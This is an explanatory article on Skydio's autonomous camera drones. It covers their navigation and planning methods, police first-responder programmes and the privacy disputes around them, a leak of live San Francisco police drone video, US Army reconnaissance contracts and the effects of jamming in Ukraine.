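# Skydio's autonomous drones in policing, war and China's sanctions

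## The company and how its drones fly themselves

Skydio is an American manufacturer of small camera drones, based in San Mateo, California. It sells to police and fire departments, armies, and operators of infrastructure such as bridges and power lines. Its main selling point is autonomy. People choose the mission, and software on board works out where the drone is, avoids obstacles and picks a path, so nobody has to steer.

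Adam Bry, Abraham Bachrach and Matt Donahoe founded Skydio in 2014. Bry and Bachrach had researched flight without GPS in MIT's Robust Robotics Group, then worked on Project Wing, Google's drone-delivery project. That year DJI, the Chinese company that dominated consumer drones, tried to buy the start-up. The founders flew to Shenzhen, met DJI's leadership and said no. According to DroneXL's *Skydio’s Adam Bry Says DJI Tried To Buy The Company In 2014*, Bry felt that DJI "didn't really understand the importance of autonomy". DroneXL reasonably treats this as a founder's side of the story, since DJI was shipping its own tracking and obstacle avoidance by the time Skydio had products.

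Those products were the R1 (2018) and the Skydio 2 (2019, $999), both built to follow and film a person. The X2 (2020) added folding arms and a thermal camera for military and corporate buyers. In August 2023 Skydio stopped selling to consumers, and a month later it launched the X10, which is still its main drone and has a military version, the X10D. Skydio's *Meet the Family of Flying Robots Serving the Needs of Industries* lists the X10 at 31 by 26 inches, with a practical flight time of 30 to 32 minutes. Its size makes it a poor fit for doorways, and its flight time typically keeps it within three miles of its launch point. Two newer aircraft are meant to address these limits. DroneDJ's *Skydio expands drone lineup with indoor R10, long-range F10* (2025) described the R10, a 1.7-pound indoor drone ten inches square, and the F10, a fixed-wing aircraft that Skydio (2026) unveiled as the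 F10 Lightrunner in September 2026.

The founders published their MIT research in full, including the equations. Skydio's talks, interviews and data sheets about its commercial software name the components and give some numbers but few algorithms. Anyone describing how an X10 works internally therefore has to infer some of the steps.

### Position

A drone carries an inertial measurement unit, a chip that senses rotation and acceleration. The software adds up the accelerations to get speed and the speeds to get position, but the errors add up too. If it misjudges the drone's tilt by one degree, it mistakes part of gravity for a sideways acceleration of about 0.17 m/s², and after ten seconds its position estimate is wrong by roughly 8.5 metres. Bry, Bachrach and Roy (2012), in *State Estimation for Aggressive Flight in GPS-Denied Environments Using Onboard Sensing*, traced most of their position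 drift to this mistake. The drone therefore needs another sensor that observes its surroundings to correct the estimate.

The sensor in their experiment was a laser scanner on a small fixed-wing plane, which flew at 6 to 10 m/s in an indoor space of about 12 by 20 metres. At each step the software predicted the plane's state from the inertial readings. It then generated candidate positions around the prediction, scored each by how well the laser scan fitted a 3D map made beforehand, and moved the estimate towards those that fitted best. Standard filter equations passed the correction on to speed and orientation. Because the candidates varied only in position, the software needed 100 of them instead of the 2,000 required by the plain method, so the onboard computer could keep up.

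The results fell well short of a self-flying drone, since a person piloted the plane and the map already existed. The researchers left both autonomous flight and cameras to future work, and expected cameras to be especially hard to use at speed because of motion blur and the computing load. Bachrach was already working with cameras. In *Estimation, planning, and mapping for autonomous flight using an RGB-D camera*, Bachrach, Prentice and colleagues (2012) controlled a quadrotor indoors with a camera that records depth as well as colour.

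Skydio's drones navigate using ordinary cameras and a method called visual-inertial odometry. The software picks out distinctive points in one image, such as corners and edges, finds them again in the next, and works out what camera movement would explain the shift. The inertial unit tracks the motion between images and determines its scale. *Tackling Extreme Visual Conditions for Autonomous UAVs In the Wild* (2020), by Skydio's head of autonomy, Hayk Martiros, gives the fullest public account of the company's version. Martiros explains that the system solves simultaneously for the drone's motion, the positions of the points, the inertial unit's biases, and the optical properties of the lenses, which change with temperature. It also corrects for the rolling shutter, which exposes each row of an image at a slightly different moment and so skews the picture in a fast turn. If nearby points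 are moving, the software checks them against the inertial readings and weighs vision against GPS. Skydio still says the X10D uses visual-inertial odometry to navigate without GPS, but it is unclear how much of the 2020 design remains.

### Depth, and why it limits speed

To avoid a tree the drone needs its distance, and it gets this by comparing overlapping views. The X2's data sheet, from Skydio, describes six paired cameras that supply depth for a 3D map, which the drone updates as it flies. The textbook formula for two parallel cameras is

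$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where $Z$ is the distance to a point, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $B$ the gap between the cameras, and $d$ the disparity, meaning how many pixels the point shifts from one image to the other. Distant points shift less. A small matching error $\delta d$ produces a depth error of about

$$\delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2}{fB}\,\delta d$$

so the error grows with the square of the distance.

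If a drone's cameras have a focal length $f$ of 500 pixels, sit 10 cm apart and match image points to within a quarter of a pixel, the depth error is about 12 cm at a distance of 5 metres and 2 metres at a distance of 20 metres. These figures are illustrative, not Skydio's.

Now add braking. A drone moving at speed $v$ that can slow down at rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. With $a$ = 5 m/s², the same illustrative drone faces this:

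| Speed | Stopping distance | Depth error at that distance | Width of a half-inch wire in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 0.03 m | 2.5 pixels |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 0.5 m | 0.6 pixels |
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 2.5 m | 0.3 pixels |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 8 m | 0.2 pixels |

A drone's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, and its depth error grows with the square of distance. The depth error at the point where braking must begin therefore grows with the fourth power of speed, so doubling the speed makes it sixteen times larger. A processing delay of a fifth of a second at 20 m/s adds another 4 metres to the stopping distance. Large buildings are still easy to stop for because the planner can allow a generous margin, but branches are harder, so a drone has to slow down among trees.

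Skydio drones estimate depth better than two fixed cameras would because they also compare images taken at different moments. The drone moves between those images, which widens the gap between viewpoints. Its fisheye lenses need a more general version of the formula, but the geometry is the same.

More pixels help directly, because $f$ is measured in pixels, and Skydio has added a great many.

| | R1 (2018) | Skydio 2 (2019) | X10 and X10D (2023) |
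|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation cameras | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Total navigation pixels | 3 million | 46 million | 192 million |
| Processor | Nvidia TX1 | Nvidia TX2 | Nvidia Jetson Orin, with a Qualcomm chip |
| Top speed | 25 mph | 36 mph | 45 mph |

The R1's camera count comes from IEEE Spectrum, and the first two pixel totals come from SlashGear's *Skydio 2 Drone Answers All My Autopilot Requests*. The last total comes from a Skydio data sheet for the X10D, which lists six cameras of 32 megapixels each. Each camera has about four times as many pixels as one on the Skydio 2. If the angle of view is similar and the software uses the full image, depth error at a given distance roughly halves. Top speed rose along with resolution, but the motors and airframes also changed.

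Skydio's drones use deep neural networks to match pixels, then use geometry to turn the matches into positions, Martiros explained in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside AI*. Training the networks was difficult because no person can label the true depth of every pixel in billions of flight images. One of Skydio's solutions was to add artificial suns to real images and penalise the network when the glare changed its depth estimate.

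Computing power is also limited. Bachrach (2021), in *Skydio Autonomy Engine*, estimated that one extra watt of computing shortens a flight by about ten seconds, as do four extra grams of weight.

### Following a subject and planning the path

Once the drone has a map of its surroundings, it can follow a person or vehicle through them. A detector finds the subject in the image, and the software predicts where the subject will go next so that the drone doesn't lag behind by flying to the last known position. Skydio calls the current version of this feature Shadow. It uses the subject's speed, direction and appearance to find them again after they pass behind an obstacle, and it can switch between colour and thermal cameras.

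The planner then needs a path that keeps the subject in view, hits nothing and is within the drone's physical powers. The founders' academic answer is in Richter, Bry and Roy (2013), in *Polynomial Trajectory Planning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight in Dense Indoor Environments*. Their method first searches the map for a short route made of straight lines, ignoring how a quadrotor moves. It reduces the route to a few waypoints and joins them with polynomial curves, chosen to minimise

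$$J = \int \left(\frac{d^4x}{dt^4}\right)^2 dt + k_T \sum_i T_i$$

and likewise for the other two directions and the heading. The fourth derivative of position is called snap. A quadrotor's motor commands depend on it, so a path with little snap asks for no sudden changes of thrust. The second term charges for time, with $T_i$ the duration of each segment, and the single setting $k_T$ decides how aggressively the drone flies.

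A smooth curve can hit an obstacle that the straight line avoided. When that happens, the method adds a waypoint halfway along the straight segment and solves again, repeating until the curve is clear. It also starts with a slow flight and shortens the segment times until the quantity it minimizes stops falling or a motor reaches its limit. On one test problem, the procedure took 3 seconds and found a 35.5-metre path. A rival method that searched directly over curves ran for 120 seconds and returned a rougher path of 40.4 metres. The quadrotor then flew paths planned this way through an MIT laboratory at up to 8 m/s, again with a laser scanner and a map made beforehand.

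The last step is control. The curve and its derivatives determine the thrust and tilt the drone needs at each instant, which can be calculated with algebra alone. The controller commands that thrust and tilt and adds corrections in proportion to the errors in position, speed, orientation and rotation.

Skydio's commercial planner has to solve a harder problem, because the map is still growing while the drone flies. Bachrach described it as one large optimisation that weighs more than 50 objectives, including rotor speeds, aerodynamics, obstacles and smooth filming, and runs 500 iterations a second. At top speed, the Skydio 2 moves about 3 cm between iterations. Constant replanning has probably replaced the 2013 sequence of route, curve and repair, though Skydio has not published the objectives or their weights. The KeyFrame filming feature still uses something close to the old curves. The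 pilot sets a few viewpoints, and the software joins them with a smooth spline.

Users can adjust one setting, the size of the safety bubble around the drone. Martiros put its normal size at about one metre, and pilots can shrink it in steps to get through a narrow doorway.

### Where the method fails

In a 2020 talk, Martiros spoke with unusual frankness about the problems caused by thin branches, sun glare, motion blur, reflections, blank walls and ceilings, water drops, and dirty lenses. Most of these make the matching step fail. Every patch of a blank wall looks the same, for example, so the system can't determine the disparity. Glass is worse because the cameras record either the room behind the pane or the reflection in it. Both triangulate to points beyond the glass, so the map shows free space where the pane is.

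Thin wires disappear at a distance because, as the table shows, a half-inch wire 10 metres away is less than one pixel wide to the illustrative drone's cameras. Skydio currently claims that its drones avoid obstacles as small as a half-inch wire, but it doesn't say at what speed, and a faster drone has to detect the wire from farther away. Software can fill in some of what the cameras miss. SlashGear reported at the Skydio 2's launch that the drone could recognise power lines and extrapolate the parts it could not see. This helps when the surroundings provide clues, but there may be none around a single stray cable.

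Fast flight blurs the images, which makes estimates of position as well as depth less accurate. *Self-Supervised Monocular Visual Drone Model Identification through Improved Occlusion Handling* (2025) cites the 2019 AlphaPilot drone race as an example. The runner-up used visual-inertial odometry, while the winner combined inertial readings with a model of how the drone responds to its motors.

Skydio's software is designed to detect problems during flight. If one region of a camera's image is repeatedly inconsistent with the others over many different backgrounds, the lens is probably dirty, so the software ignores that region and warns the pilot to land and clean it. In other failures, the drone may hover and wait for a person, or retrace its path. Martiros pointed out that too much caution is also a fault, because a drone that avoids nonexistent obstacles flies erratically. The X2 data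 sheet lists detection of static obstacles only, which excludes birds and other aircraft.

Darkness used to rule out autonomous flight because cameras have nothing to match without light. NightSense, an option on the X10, adds visible or infrared lamps to the drone, so the rest of the system can work as it does by day within the lamps' reach. The light falling on an obstacle weakens with the square of its distance, so a drone in full darkness should have less warning than in daylight and ought to fly more slowly. The lamps also don't help the drone detect glass.

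### From an emergency call to a launch

A pilot doesn't need to be near a drone that can reliably fly itself. Police and fire departments rely on this ability in drone as first responder (DFR) programmes, which send a drone to an emergency call, often before officers arrive. The drone waits in a weatherproof box called a dock, usually on a roof, where it launches, lands and recharges with nobody present.

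When someone dials 911, the call reaches Skydio's DFR Command software through the police department's systems. The software links to more than 25 dispatch, emergency-call, gunshot-detection and body-camera systems (DroneXL, 2026). An operator selects the destination, and planning software called Pathfinder works out a route that accounts for terrain, buildings, airspace rules and the department's flight policies. The drone then leaves its dock and flies the route at a constant height above the ground. At top speed in still air, the X10 flies three miles in four minutes. Allowing another four minutes for the return, a 30-minute battery leaves about 22 minutes at the scene.

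During the outbound flight, the pilot has little to do with the controls and can read up on the call. People still make the policing decisions, which are whether a call warrants a drone, what to point the camera at, whether to follow a person who walks away, and when to leave. The pilot can take over the steering at any time. An officer who has launched a drone by hand in the field can pass it to a pilot in a command centre, using a function that Skydio calls Remote Flight Deck.

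These flights are beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning the pilot cannot see the aircraft, and in the United States they need permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). DroneXL reports that the FAA now lets one pilot fly four X10s at once. In 2021, Bachrach outlined this progression from an operator on site, to one remote operator per drone, to one operator for many drones.

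Skydio uses its cloud service, rather than the drones' cameras, to keep four drones in the same airspace clear of each other. Connected drones share their positions, and the flight with lower priority gives way. The pilot is notified and can intervene. The system covers only Skydio drones on Skydio's network, so it excludes news helicopters and hobbyists' drones. When a pilot takes the controls of one X10, for example to look through a window, software controls the other three until the pilot is done.

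## Police use and the dispute over surveillance

Chula Vista, a Californian city of about 280,000 people near the Mexican border, started the first drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programme on 22 October 2018. Its police flew drones from the roof of their headquarters to 911 calls. At first the drones stayed within a mile, but in May 2019 the FAA allowed flights of up to three miles, beyond the pilot's line of sight. By November 2021 the department had five launch sites. Other forces followed. By late 2024 about 1,500 American police and sheriff's departments flew drones of some kind, 150% more than in 2018, according to Axios' *How San Francisco police use AI-powered drones* (2025).

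### Chula Vista's drones and flight records

Chula Vista built its record mostly on Chinese drones. According to the Chula Vista Police Department's *Drone Program*, it bought two DJI Matrice 210 V2s in August 2019 and seven larger DJI M300s in September 2020. M300s and newer M350s were still its main DFR aircraft in May 2026, according to a San Diego Union-Tribune article that UAS Vision reprinted as *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program* (2026). DroneXL (2026) adds that the department has flown the Skydio 2 in "mixed roles" and doesn't use Skydio's DFR Command software. The department's results are therefore evidence about sending drones to emergency calls, but not about the X10's performance. Fritz Reber, the police captain who developed the programme, now works for Skydio.

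In 2024 WIRED analysed 22.3 million coordinates from flight paths published by the department, covering flights between July 2021 and September 2023. It estimated that an average flight potentially exposed about 4,700 residents to the drone's camera, and it found more exposure in poorer areas. The flight paths show who lives below the drone but not whom the camera filmed.

The department's policy bans general surveillance and patrol, and a police spokesman, Manny Salazar, told the Union-Tribune that "we only use them for high-priority calls". The department says one launch site covers the western part of the city, which has about 30% of the land and produces about 70% of the priority calls. Demand therefore probably explains much of the disparity in where the drones go, but they repeatedly fly over people who live near a launch site, whether or not anyone on their street has called the police.

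Salazar's claim about high-priority calls is harder to accept. Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024), summarising WIRED's investigation, reported that the drones responded to calls ranging from noise complaints to homicides. DroneXL (2025) reported that 17% of the 8,883 flights between January 2022 and February 2024 were for general disturbances.

The public can see the drones' routes, but the city fought to withhold the video. Arturo Castañares, publisher of the newspaper La Prensa San Diego, requested drone footage under California's public-records law, and the city argued that all of it was investigative and therefore exempt. In *Castañares v. Superior Court*, an appeals court rejected that blanket exemption. A flight to look at a stray mountain lion or a water leak, for example, isn't necessarily part of a criminal investigation. The California Supreme Court declined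 to review the decision, leaving it as precedent statewide. In 2025 a court ordered the city to release redacted videos, and the city also had to pay Castañares's legal fees. DroneXL (2026) estimated that the city spent more than $1 million on the four-year case, which concerned 25 routine videos.

### What the response times show

By May 2026 Chula Vista's drones had gone to more than 25,000 calls and arrived before officers on 17,170 of them, or about 69%. They took 97 seconds on average on those calls, but this isn't the programme's typical response time because it excludes calls where an officer arrived first. Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025) gives an average of four to five minutes for drones answering 911 calls, compared with six to nine minutes for officers.

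The missing calls probably don't explain the whole gap between 97 seconds and four minutes. If both figures were measured the same way and covered the same period, the remaining 31% of flights would have had to average more than nine minutes, which is very slow for trips of three miles or less. More likely, one figure is timed from the drone's launch and the other from when the call comes in. The comparison with officers is more useful, and it puts the drone perhaps two to four minutes ahead.

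Figures from other departments vary widely. New Castle County, Delaware, reported that its drones arrived first at 756 of 844 calls, or 90%. In Orlando's trial, drones arrived first at only a third of calls. Nashville reported response times of two minutes for drones and 15 for officers, but the officers' time suggests that the comparison includes calls that patrol cars don't rush to. Roebuck (2026) reported in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S* that Axon, the police-equipment company that sells Skydio's drones, claims to cut priority response times by "as much as 65%". That is the best result among its customers, so new buyers can't assume they will match it. Results also depend on where a department puts its docks, how many patrol cars it has nearby, and which calls it counts.

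Even a large lead wouldn't show that the call ended better. A drone can't break up a fight or stop someone bleeding, but it helps if the video changes what people do next, and there are plausible examples. In October 2023 a Chula Vista drone gave officers a more accurate location for a man trapped in a burning car, and they pulled him out. Dan Peak, the acting police chief, says drones have prevented shootings by showing officers whether a reported gun is real. He may be right, but nobody can observe how those calls would have gone without the drone.

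Chula Vista reports that patrol officers didn't need to attend 4,629 of its drone programme's 25,000 calls, or about 18.5%. The Chula Vista Police Department's *Annual Report of CVPD’s Military Equipment Use* lists 3,114 drone-as-first-responder flights in 2024 and annual costs of $1.5 million, or about $480 a flight. If the usual 18.5% applied that year, the drones saved about 580 police visits at roughly $2,600 each. That's a lot to pay for a saved trip, so the programme's main justification has to be safer and better-informed responses, which the department's statistics barely measure.

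The arrest figures are also unclear. Chula Vista says that drones played a role in 4,138 arrests, about one for every six flights. DroneXL reported in 2025 that only 21 of the 8,883 flights it covered led to arrests or citations, and that 32% produced no written report. The two counts are probably based on different definitions of a drone's contribution. "Played a role" could include an arrest that officers would have made anyway.

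A better test would compare injuries, use of force, arrests and officer hours on similar calls with and without a drone available. In Chula Vista, the weekday pilot's shift ends at 7 p.m., so researchers could compare calls shortly before and after that time, adjusting for darkness and the different mix of incidents. A department could also assign the drone at random among eligible non-urgent calls.

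Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, has linked the company's docked drones to a 30% fall in San Francisco's crime and a fall of nearly 50% in car thefts, according to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Skydio CEO* (2026). The timing alone can't establish that link. Crime was falling in many American cities, and Measure E, which San Francisco voters passed in 2024, loosened limits on car chases and police cameras as well as drones. The police logged about 1,400 drone launches between May 2024 and March 2026, an average of two a day. Drones could deter some thieves who never encounter one, but measuring that effect would require comparing San Francisco with places that didn't get drones at the same time.

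### San Francisco's open video feeds

San Francisco's police began their programme in 2024 with six drones and now have 98. A $9.4 million donation from the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen paid for much of the expansion. ABC7 News' *A look at SFPD's new drone program* found that flights were concentrated in the Mission, South of Market and the Tenderloin, and that stolen vehicles were the most common reason for them. The police also made 274 training flights in January 2026.

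In December 2025, someone with access to the department's Skydio software created a ReadyLink, a web address that shows live video from selected drones. The link covered five drones, required no access code and was set to last a year. It ended up in a public archive of web addresses, where security researchers Sam Curry and Maik Robert found it in June 2026. They recorded about 48 hours of the feeds, reported the problem to Skydio about two days after finding the link, and shared the recordings with WIRED, which published its investigation in July.

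The recordings covered 20 flights and included more than three hours of colour video, about as much thermal video, the drones' positions, and six pilots' names and email addresses. The footage shows how effective the drones can be in a pursuit. Within an hour, four Skydio drones followed a man suspected of stealing from a vehicle. One zoomed in on his number plate and kept his SUV centred in the frame until he pulled over. When he hid behind a parked car, two drones watched him from different angles while officers closed in and tackled him.

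Other flights are harder to justify from the video. A drone followed a car carrying two young men, one of whom the police had recorded as suspicious, until they got out and started playing basketball. Another, sent to look for a prowler, zoomed in on a young person sitting on a roof with headphones on, then flew away.

WIRED and the researchers attributed the exposure to the police department's misuse of the software, not to an error by Skydio. The police said that outsiders had "improperly obtained and accessed" an "internal restricted link", a poor description of a link that anyone could open without a password. In *No data breach but plenty we can do better*, Bry replied that nobody had hacked Skydio and nothing had technically gone wrong with its software. But he wrote that the product made it "much too easy" to create a long-lived, unprotected link, and he apologised to the department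 and the city.

The police and Skydio share the blame. The police chose the settings, and Skydio sold software that allowed a year of open access to live police video. According to Bry, the software also gave customers no way to see who was watching. That weakens the department's assurance that it had no information about other viewers, since its tools couldn't have shown them. The police say they have tightened their sharing rules, and Bry says Skydio is making links more secure and giving customers more control over access.

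### Bystanders, retention and mission creep

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had objected to DFR programmes long before the leak. They worry about footage of bystanders, how long police keep it, flights over protests, and mission creep, in which police get drones for emergencies and gradually use them for much more. The leak let critics check some of these worries against records of complete flights.

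Jay Stanley, who wrote the ACLU's 2023 paper on the programmes, watched the videos and noticed that nobody in them looked up. Police often answer that they have flown helicopters for decades. Stanley responds that people can hear a helicopter, but a small drone can follow someone without their knowledge. He fears that once people understand this, they will behave outdoors as if the police were always watching.

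The videos also showed furniture and people inside apartments. San Francisco's policy tells pilots to keep cameras on areas necessary to the mission and to turn them away from private places. Salazar says pilots in Chula Vista may point the camera down only when the drone is directly over the call. Stanley argues that the San Francisco videos show that a forward-facing camera does not protect privacy on the way to a call.

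Geometry partly supports him. If a drone flies at 200 feet with its camera level, and the camera's view extends 20 degrees below the horizontal, the ground comes into view about 550 feet ahead. The camera misses the garden directly below but films those farther along the route, and in a district of tall buildings it points straight at upper-floor windows. The rule is still worth having because pointing the camera forward reduces close views of people below, but it protects a low-rise suburb better than central San Francisco.

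San Francisco requires police to delete footage within 30 days if it has no value as evidence. Stanley would prefer that police not record such footage at all, because any stored video can leak and AI can now search far more of it than people could watch. This leak exposed live video, so a deletion rule wouldn't have prevented it, but less filming would have limited what strangers saw.

Whether San Francisco's police drone flights show mission creep depends partly on the department's rules. The department says it may use drones only for active criminal investigations, to assist or replace vehicle pursuits, and for training. But the leaked flights included an apartment visit that police recorded as both a well-being check and a missing-person case. Stanley found a well-being check logged under "Criminal Investigation". Looking for a missing person doesn't obviously fit the department's list,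 though it may well be a good use of a drone.

The programme kept growing during this dispute, and by July 2026 San Francisco's drones had flown more that year than in all of 2025 (KQED, 2026). The police department then proposed a new drone policy, Department General Order 10.12. On 1 September the city's elected public defender, Manohar Raju, and other signatories urged the Police Commission to reject it. They argued in their letter, *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (San Francisco Public Defender, 2026), that the order unlawfully expanded drone use and invited invasions of privacy. The department had admitted that it bought its first drones in 2024 without the authorisation that state law required.

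Stanley also questions whether many of the flights were useful. Some drones flew around and returned to base, and others arrived after officers and seemed to add nothing. He accepts that a flight that finds nothing can still save an officer a trip. He proposes that independent criminologists follow the whole process, from the emergency call to the officers' radio traffic, and publish the share of flights that helped. Their findings would provide the evidence needed to judge Bry's claim that the drones have an "obvious, life-saving impact", which he wants critics to take into account.

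### Protest flights in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department began a drone-as-first-responder (DFR) trial with Skydio in June 2025. In February 2026 its civilian commission unanimously approved a $2.1 million donation through the Los Angeles Police Foundation to help pay for the programme, alongside a $1.8 million grant to fight retail theft. Flight data later showed the department's drones over protests against President Trump and against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests*.

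Flight data alone can't prove the headline's claim of "secret spying". A track shows that a drone was above a crowd, but not whether its camera was recording, whether it zoomed in on faces, or what the police did with the video. Police can have ordinary reasons to be there, such as an assault, a medical emergency or a blocked road. Matching each flight to an emergency call and checking records of how long the drone stayed and what it filmed would help separate those cases from general monitoring.

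Still, the flights matter even if the police never identified a protester, because people may stay away from a protest if they expect to be filmed. The San Francisco letter made a similar argument about free speech, and the *Chula Vista Police Department* entry in the EFF's Atlas of Surveillance lists watching crowds from above among the uses of police drones. A department could address much of this concern by requiring a specific incident before a drone flies over a protest and publishing the reason afterwards, which protesters could check more easily than a general promise to respect privacy.

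### Axon's investment

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, has sold Skydio's drones for years. On 5 November 2026 it announced that it would invest another $1.2 billion in Skydio and become the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to public-safety agencies in the United States and Canada. SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026) reported that the deal values Skydio at $5.2 billion before the investment and adds about 20 percentage points to Axon's stake. Axon will pay in cash and shares. Some of the money will fund Skydio's growth and some will go to existing shareholders. The companies expect to complete the transactions in late 2026 and early 2027.

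Even before the new deal, Axon was Skydio's exclusive reseller to public safety worldwide and its partner for managing digital evidence (Skydio, 2021). The new deal involves far more money. Buying drones and body cameras from one supplier and keeping the footage in one system is convenient for police. It also gives Axon's choices about storage, sharing and access more influence over how departments handle drone video, and San Francisco's open link shows how much a default setting can matter.

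Axon and Skydio considered a full acquisition but decided against it, according to *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition* (Page, 2026). Axon's stake will carry no voting rights, and Skydio will remain independent and keep control of its defence business.

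## Military use, Ukraine and the question of weapons

The defence business that Skydio keeps under the Axon deal is based on a platoon's need to know what is behind the next building or ridge before anyone walks there. A drone that fits in a rucksack lets the platoon, typically 30 to 40 soldiers, look for itself instead of sending scouts or asking a larger unit for an aircraft.

The US Army's first such quadcopter was the RQ-28A, its version of Skydio's X2D. It weighs less than five pounds and can hover over a street or land on a perch and keep watching, according to *New short range reconnaissance capability begins fielding to Soldiers* (Hylton, 2022). A platoon can use it as an observation post or to screen its position. When the first 30 systems reached the Army's drone school at Fort Benning, Georgia, in September 2022, the instructors had no written tactics for them, so they had to develop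 some by experiment.

Platoons also use these drones to find targets, so an unarmed X10D can be part of an attack. DroneXL reported that Bry calls the X10D a "hunter" that locates things for "killer" drones to fly into and destroy.

### What the Army has bought

The Army buys these drones through its Short Range Reconnaissance (SRR) programme, in stages called tranches. More than 30 companies offered drones for Tranche 1, and the Army tested five finalists. In February 2022 Skydio announced that it had won a contract worth $20.2 million in its first year and up to $99.8 million over five years. Defense Daily's *Skydio Nabs Army Short-Range Drone Contract* cites an Army spokesman who said the award dated from the previous November. The Army planned to receive 1,083 systems by early 2025.

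In November 2024 the Army chose Teal Drones, a subsidiary of Red Cat, for the second tranche of its Short-Range Reconnaissance program. The decision at first looked like a defeat for Skydio, and Wessling (2024), in *Red Cat wins U.S. Army next-gen drone contract over Skydio*, wrote that Red Cat had replaced the company. But the Army's spokesman did not disclose whether Teal's drone would be the only one selected, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Red Cat’s small quadcopter for 2nd Short-Range Reconnaissance tranche* (2024).

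Army documents from 2025 show that Skydio shares Tranche 2 with Red Cat, the first publicly confirmed winner. In April the Army's drone office received an urgent request to equip a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division with Tranche 2 drones. Skydio's X10Ds arrived within a month, while the Black Widow, made by Red Cat's subsidiary Teal, was still being readied, according to *Army accelerates fielding of advanced SUAS, enhancing combat capabilities* (U.S. Army, 2025). In August *Army begins production of second tranche of short-range reconnaissance UAS* (Ryan, 2025) described Teal as "one of two vendors", and in December *Army Awards Skydio Inc. Contract for Tranche 2 Short-Range Reconnaissance Systems* (U.S. Army, 2025) named Skydio as another.

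Skydio's share was small at first. An October 2025 award of $7.9 million brought its Tranche 2 total for the fiscal year to $12.3 million. In March 2026 the Army ordered more than 2,500 X10Ds for more than $52 million, which Skydio describes as the Army's largest purchase of small drones from one manufacturer. The order went through a reseller, Atlantic Diving Supply, and took less than 72 hours from bid to award.

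Dividing the two figures gives $20,800 per drone. Both are minimums, so the true price could be somewhat higher or lower. DroneXL gives a range of roughly $17,000 to $21,000, but the low end assumes an order of about 3,000 drones, a count DroneXL has since corrected. For comparison, Bry puts a basic civilian X10, without the advanced sensors or cloud software, at about $15,000.

The Army counts its overall goal in systems. Molinelli (2024), in *Red Cat and TEAL secure the US Army contract*, put the goal at 5,880 systems of two drones each, or 11,760 drones. If the March order counts towards that goal, it covers about 21% of the total.

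Skydio still has to compete for the Army's next purchase. In June 2026, the Army invited the makers of more than a dozen drones to a fly-off in Alabama. *Army Executes Next-Generation Platoon-Level Short Range Reconnaissance Fly-Off* (Winkler, 2026) reported that the Army kept five companies for a review of their readiness to manufacture: Skydio, Teal, Parrot, Skycutter and Vantage Robotics.

Skydio says 29 allied nations also use its drones. Israel's army is one customer, and India ordered nearly 700 of a locally built version of the X2D in 2024. Spain signed an X10D contract worth €18 million, according to DroneXL's *Tucson Launches 911 Drones Modeled to Beat Officers 91% of the Time*. Some purchases are small, such as the British navy's October tender, which Fox and Lion's *Royal Navy Opens Tender for Skydio X10D Reconnaissance Drones* (2026) values at about £120,000, enough for a handful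 of drones.

### Jamming in Ukraine

Ukraine was a hard test of Skydio's claim that its drones can navigate on their own, and the early results were poor. By June 2022 Skydio had donated dozens of X2s to the defence ministry, and supporters of Ukraine had bought hundreds more. In April 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that small American drones had made little difference at the front. According to the Kyiv Independent's summary, sources including drone executives and Ukrainian officials told the Journal that the aircraft were expensive, glitchy and hard to repair. Russian electronic warfare also sent them off course, including Skydio's, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel. Bry told the Journal that every class of American drone had a reputation in Ukraine for performing worse than other systems.

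Jamming defeated the X2D even though the drone navigated with cameras. The cameras could guide it only by day, and Skydio's 2022 announcement describes its night flight as "GPS-based". A drone also depends on its radio link to the pilot, which can be jammed however the drone navigates.

GPS is easy to jam because its signals travel about 20,000 km from the satellites and are very faint when they arrive. With a clear line of sight, the signal from a one-watt jammer 10 km away reaches a drone with more than 10,000 times the power of a GPS signal. Jamming leaves the drone without a satellite position. Spoofing, or transmitting counterfeit GPS signals, can be worse because the drone calculates a false position and may fly the wrong way.

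The radio link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and its video back. A jammer blocks the commands by transmitting more loudly on the same frequencies. With similar antennas and clear lines of sight, the ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_C}\left(\frac{d_C}{d_J}\right)^2$$

where $P_J$ and $P_C$ are the power of the jammer and the pilot's controller, and $d_J$ and $d_C$ are their distances from the drone. Suppose a one-watt controller and a ten-watt jammer are 12 km apart, with the drone on the line between them. When the drone is 4 km from the pilot, the jamming is 2.5 times as strong as the commands. At 8 km it is 40 times as strong. The link therefore gets worse as the drone approaches the enemy, which is where a scout is most useful.

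Camera-based navigation can replace much of what GPS does. The drone can hold its position, avoid obstacles and fly home, and fake GPS signals can't mislead its cameras. But cameras measure movement from a starting point, so errors accumulate. If the position estimate drifts by 1% of the distance flown, it is off by 50 metres after 5 km. That is tolerable for getting back to the platoon but poor for giving artillery a target's coordinates.

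Height makes the problem harder. For the drone in the earlier depth example, a point on the ground 100 metres below shifts by only half a pixel between the two images, so the software has to rely more on comparing images over time. At night the drone needs its infrared lamps, which soldiers with suitable night-vision equipment could see.

Nothing on board can replace the radio link, however. A drone that loses it can finish a planned route, record footage and return, but the platoon gets the pictures late and can't redirect the camera in the meantime.

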